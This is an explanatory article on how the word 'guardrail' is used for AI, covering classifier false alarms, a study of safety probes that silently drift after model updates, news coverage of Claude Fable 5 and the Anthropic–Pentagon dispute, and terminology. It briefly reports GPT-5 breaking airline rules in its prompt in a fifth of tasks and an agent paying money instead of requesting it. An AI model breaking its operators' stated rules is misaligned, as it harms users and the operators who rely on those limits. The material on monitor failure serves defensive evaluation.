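|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (100) | 95 | 5 |
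| Harmless requests (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

The service blocks 1,094 requests, and only about 9 percent of them are harmful. That share is low because harmful requests are rare, not because the classifier is bad. If 10,000 of the requests had been harmful, about 91 percent of the ones the same classifier blocked would have been harmful. A higher threshold would block fewer than the current 999 harmless requests, but it would probably also let through more than five harmful ones.

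### When the model changes underneath

A threshold can also lose the meaning it had when the operator set it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) showed this in November for probes, a type of classifier that takes little compute. Most classifiers read the text of a prompt, but a probe takes the numbers that the model computes internally while processing the prompt and combines them into a single score. Google uses probes against misuse in Gemini, according to research that Shire and Kim cite.

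Shire and Kim trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. They then measured again on an updated version of the model, keeping the same probe and threshold. They made 18 such comparisons across 16 updates of publicly available models, testing two of the updates on two datasets.

The first nine comparisons were mostly between raw models and versions trained to follow instructions. In eight of the nine, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. The other nine mostly involved updates to models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the researchers fed in the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

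In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. At that rate, the invented service above would block about 15,100 harmless requests instead of 999. The probe also caught more harmful prompts after this update, 79 percent instead of 40, because nearly all the scores had moved up. An update to another model had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about an eighteenth of their earlier rate, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 74 to 37 percent. An operator might well take longer to notice this failure, since fewer customers would complain.

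The usual quality check for classifiers, AUROC, did not reveal any of this. It measures the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons. AUROC depends only on how prompts rank against each other, so if every score rises by the same amount, it stays the same even though more prompts pass the cutoff for being flagged as harmful.

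The fix is easy once the operator knows it is needed. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold until the probe again flags 1 percent of them. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4 percent of its target. Shire and Kim assumed that an operator would leave the old threshold in place, and they make no claim about any particular product. They also used fairly small models, but the result is still a good reason to re-measure a guardrail after every update.

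### Does the name mislead?

Staff at dxw, a British digital agency, argued about the word on Slack and published both sides in June 2026 as *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* Those who wanted to drop it said a steel barrier is predictable, and when it fails, people can usually see the damage and work out what went wrong. An AI guardrail may be just a firm instruction in a prompt, or a second AI checking the first. Nobody knows exactly how likely it is to fail, but the name makes clients feel that the bad outcome can't happen.

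Their colleagues replied that physical barriers are imperfect too. People climb over balcony railings, and motorway barriers corrode without anyone telling the drivers. The word is also in the dictionary and in common use, so campaigning against it would probably waste effort. Both sides agreed that the agency should be open with clients about the risks, whatever it calls the controls.

The critics are right about prompts. GPT-5 had the airline's rules in its prompt and still broke them in a fifth of the tasks. Shire and Kim's probes also support the critics, since a barrier that loses half its strength after a software update without any visible sign is worse than a rusty one, which an inspector can see. But the criticism doesn't apply to a permission check in code. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, so the prompt doesn't need to tell it not to.

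A client who hears that a chatbot "has guardrails" can't tell which of these the supplier means. FHWA wants water-filled plastic barriers to be labeled, and a software supplier could label its guardrails too, by listing which limits are in code and giving the measured catch and false-alarm rates for the rest.

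## Guardrails in the news, and how the word relates to alignment, safeguards and safety

A newspaper reader gets even less information about guardrails than dxw's clients do. The reporter usually has room for only half a sentence about them and may not know how they work.

Claude Fable 5 is a good test case because Anthropic, which released it in June 2026, publicly explained the model's limits. Jared Perlo of NBC News wrote that it came with a "strict set of guardrails" that kept it from answering a range of questions about cybersecurity or biology, and Merriam-Webster collected his sentence as an example of usage. From that sentence alone, readers can't tell whether the guardrails were a filter, a habit the model learned in training, or both.

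According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Claude Fable 5 when a query touches certain topics. This happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average, and Anthropic admits that harmless requests will sometimes trigger it. The company also gives a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the limits lifted. It could hardly lift those limits if they were part of the model, so Perlo almost certainly meant guardrails in the engineering sense.

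The opening paragraphs of Anthropic's announcement use "safeguards" five times and never use "guardrails". But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune*, both reported them as "new guardrails". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* uses "safeguards" in one sentence and "guardrails" in the next for the same limits.

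Some of those limits stopped Fable from helping to develop advanced AI models. At first Anthropic planned to make them "invisible", so that users wouldn't know when their requests went to the weaker model. It dropped the secrecy within about a day of the launch, after AI researchers and developers objected. Anthropic said it was worried about AI development speeding up, but critics suspected that it didn't want its model to help competitors. A road guardrail is visible and is there to protect people, so a reporter who calls a hidden limit of disputed purpose a "guardrail" takes the company's side, probably without meaning to, on both its visibility and its purpose.

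Merriam-Webster also quotes Hadas Gold of CNN, who wrote in April that AI was advancing much more quickly than "legal, regulatory and social guardrails". The legal and regulatory ones are guardrails in the policy sense, while the social ones are unwritten norms, the older sense used by Henninger and Frum. She doesn't name any particular law or norm, so a reader can't check her claim.

A pure example of the journalistic sense is a sentence by Sheryl Estrada in *Fortune*, also from June. An executive had stressed to her that certain work with company data never happens outside "the platform's governance guardrails". Readers can't tell from the sentence whether these are access permissions in the software, a written company policy that employees promise to follow, or a mixture. An employee who wanted to misuse the data would find permissions much harder to get round than a policy.

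### The Pentagon dispute

This year's best example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, because many outlets described the same limits at the same time. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

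These exceptions were terms of a contract, and Fortune (2026) accurately called them "contractual guardrails". Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted Anthropic to take prohibitions out of its contracts, though the headline alone could be about software. By August, an agency story that ran in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) was using the phrase "contractual safeguards" instead.

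Other reports made the terms sound like code. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, wrote that the company had refused to eliminate safeguards "from its AI systems". According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026), Anthropic wants to put guardrails in place to stop certain uses of Claude. Someone who read only these two reports could easily think that engineers were arguing over whether to delete a filter.

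Whether a guardrail is a software filter or a contract clause matters for the Pentagon's most alarming argument. CBS News reported that officials were worried Anthropic's guardrails could get in the way of responding to a nuclear-capable missile on its way to the United States. A filter could do that by refusing an officer's request with minutes to spare. A clause wouldn't stop the officer from using the software, and any penalty would come later, when Anthropic complained of a breach or ended the service. A clause could still do harm earlier by discouraging the military from building Claude into its missile defences, but officials could solve that problem in advance by buying from another company.

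On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude if it dislikes the terms, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. But if the company refuses to change the terms, the Pentagon may not punish it by labelling it a security risk and ordering other agencies to cut ties. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reported that the judge called this retaliation.

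### Four words, one payment

News stories often use "safety", "alignment", "safeguards" and "guardrails" interchangeably, but the words name different things. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a simple example that shows the difference. A user tells an AI agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30 instead.

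Safety here means that the user doesn't lose money. Alignment means that the model does what the user meant, which it didn't do in this case. Safeguards are the measures that prevent or limit the loss, such as a cap on transfers, a confirmation screen, or a support team that can reverse a payment. "Guardrail" is a metaphor for some of these measures. Most engineers would use it for a check that stops the transfer before it goes through.

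She and colleagues built such a check, called ProvenanceGuard. For each action an agent proposes, it tests whether the chosen tool serves the user's request, then whether every detail, such as the amount, can be traced to the request or an earlier step, and finally whether the request has only one reasonable reading. If a user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent might pay it or reject it, so it should ask which the user meant. The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a second model to judge each action. Across 11 models, that simpler judge got 44.3 percent of the misaligned cases wrong on one benchmark, while ProvenanceGuard got 2.1 percent wrong. On a second benchmark, the error rate fell less, from 32.4 to 18.7 percent.

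The check makes the system safer, but it doesn't make the model better aligned. The model will propose the wrong payment as often as before, and if someone switches off the check, Daniel will receive the $30.

A system can also be safe because it lacks the ability to do harm, regardless of its guardrails or alignment. An agent that isn't capable enough to use the payment tool can't send Daniel anything, however badly it misreads the request. That protection ends when a more capable model replaces the current one, even if nobody has weakened a check.

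| Word | What it names | Where it sits | Who can change it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A goal | In what happens to people | Nobody directly | Someone comes to harm |
| Alignment | A property of the model | Inside the model | The developer, mostly by training | The model does or pursues something its developers or users didn't intend |
| Safeguards | Measures against harm | In training, software, contracts or staff procedures | Whoever runs each measure | A measure is missing, or harm gets past it |
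| Guardrails | An image for some of those measures | Usually in software around the model, or in a law or contract | The operator, the lawmakers or the parties to the contract | A filter misses a harmful request, or a company breaks a rule |

She and her colleagues use "misalignment" for single actions, including honest misunderstandings. Other researchers use it for a model's aims, and some use it only for malicious behaviour. A model with good aims could still misread "handle", so a report that an agent was "misaligned" may describe anything from a mistake to a hostile plan.

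Confusing guardrails with safeguards, the last two rows of the table, can be expensive. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, defines guardrails as filters around an AI system and warns that legal teams often misunderstand what these can reliably prevent. It argues that a company that relies on them alone exposes itself to significant liability. A lawyer who takes "guardrails" to mean "safeguards" may assume that somebody has also audited the training data and arranged for staff to review complaints.

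### Is a trained refusal a guardrail?

Researchers disagree about whether a refusal that comes only from training, with no filter involved, counts as a guardrail. An example is a model that declines to help plan a cyberattack because its developer trained it to decline.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action while the system is running, which would exclude governance paperwork. His main reason is that an organisation can satisfy every governance standard on paper while its AI agent runs with no meaningful control over what it does. Calling the paperwork a guardrail too would hide that gap.

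He also wants engineers to put each rule where it can work. A rule suits a runtime guardrail if software has the relevant facts before the action and can apply a clear test, if interrupting the agent is tolerable, and if a later review would come too late. In his example of an agent that buys supplies for a company, a rule that a human must approve any purchase above €5,000 easily meets these conditions. A rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly belongs in the system's design and in later audits, because no simple test for fairness exists.

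To make a rule concrete, Koch writes it as a list of seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

These are the actor (a), the action (x), the thing it affects (r), the condition (φ), the decision (δ), the evidence (ε) and the owner (o). One example is the rule that only approved suppliers may receive orders. The purchasing agent may create an order against a supplier's record if the supplier is on the approved list. The software allows or denies the order and keeps a signed record, and the procurement department answers for the rule. A trained refusal is hard to write out like this because the condition is spread through the model's training, and no separate step makes the decision or records it.

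Koch's list also works well on news stories. In its sentence about Claude, Bloomberg names the actions (surveillance and weapons development) but leaves out the decision and the evidence. It doesn't say whether the software would refuse or Anthropic's lawyers would object afterwards, or how either would detect such uses.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) uses the word in its broader sense, counting training among the existing approaches to guardrails, along with prompts, limits on which words a model can produce next, and outside filters. Listing them together makes sense because each trades breadth against strength, and an engineer choosing between them needs to compare them. Training affects a model's answers on almost any subject, but it only makes bad ones less likely. A limit on the output format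 can guarantee that an answer is valid computer code, but not that the code does anything sensible.

But Ramnauth and colleagues want the field to go beyond training. They work on AI for settings such as autism therapy and schools, where harm often builds up over a conversation. A tutor that starts at the right level may drift into explanations that are too advanced. A mental-health assistant may miss a crisis because the signs are spread over several messages, none alarming on its own. They propose a second model that watches the whole exchange and can block or redirect the first. They largely agree with Koch about what to build, but disagree about what to call the older methods.

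Koch's usage seems better for most purposes, because it separates limits that an operator can remove from limits that only retraining can change. Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to selected customers by lifting some of the limits around it. And anyone who downloads a publicly available model gets its trained refusals along with it, but not the filters on the developer's own servers. (They can still weaken the refusals by training the model further.)

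A trained refusal is a safeguard because the developer put it there to prevent harm. It is also weak evidence of alignment, since a model can learn to decline one kind of request and still behave badly in situations its training didn't cover.

### Does anyone gain from a vague word?

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the AI industry uses terms such as "hallucination", "agent" and "alignment" that have both a rich everyday meaning, which impresses the public, and a narrow technical one, which experts can fall back on when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting". It requires only a predictable misunderstanding that benefits the speaker, not an intention to deceive. "Alignment", for example, suggests harmony with human values, but developers often measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match people's preferences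 in a set of comparisons. They add that programmers working on an older kind of AI would have called unintended behaviour a bug.

LaCroix and colleagues are mostly concerned with words that make software sound human, which "guardrail" doesn't. Their argument still fits a supplier who lets a client imagine a steel barrier, then falls back on the technical meaning after something goes wrong. It fits politicians less well, because a senator who calls for guardrails has no technical definition to fall back on. LaCroix and colleagues also mention the "empty signifier" of political theory, a word so open that people with conflicting demands can unite behind it. That is much closer to how senators with different bills in mind can all call for guardrails.

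*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) makes a similar complaint about "safety". It counts words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Mentions of "safe" and its variants rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, while "ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. The paper concludes that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that this favours technical staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects.

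The counts don't quite show that. "Ethics" was rare on the site, with no mentions before 2019 and two that year, so there was very little use of it for "safety" to replace. The counts also combine different senses of a word. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a program uses to choose its next action, rather than in the sense of government policy. The site's labels are better evidence for the complaint. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

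There is still a decent case for using the vague word. LaCroix and colleagues accept that ordinary ambiguity is often productive and that sciences normally start with inexact terms. When Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon talks on 17 February, the negotiations were private and its source was anonymous, so outsiders could not be sure whether Anthropic would get its limits as a clause, a technical block or both. By writing "guardrails", the reporter could describe what the company wanted without guessing at the form. That reason no longer applies once the form is known, when being precise takes little effort. Four days later, *Fortune* added the word "contractual".
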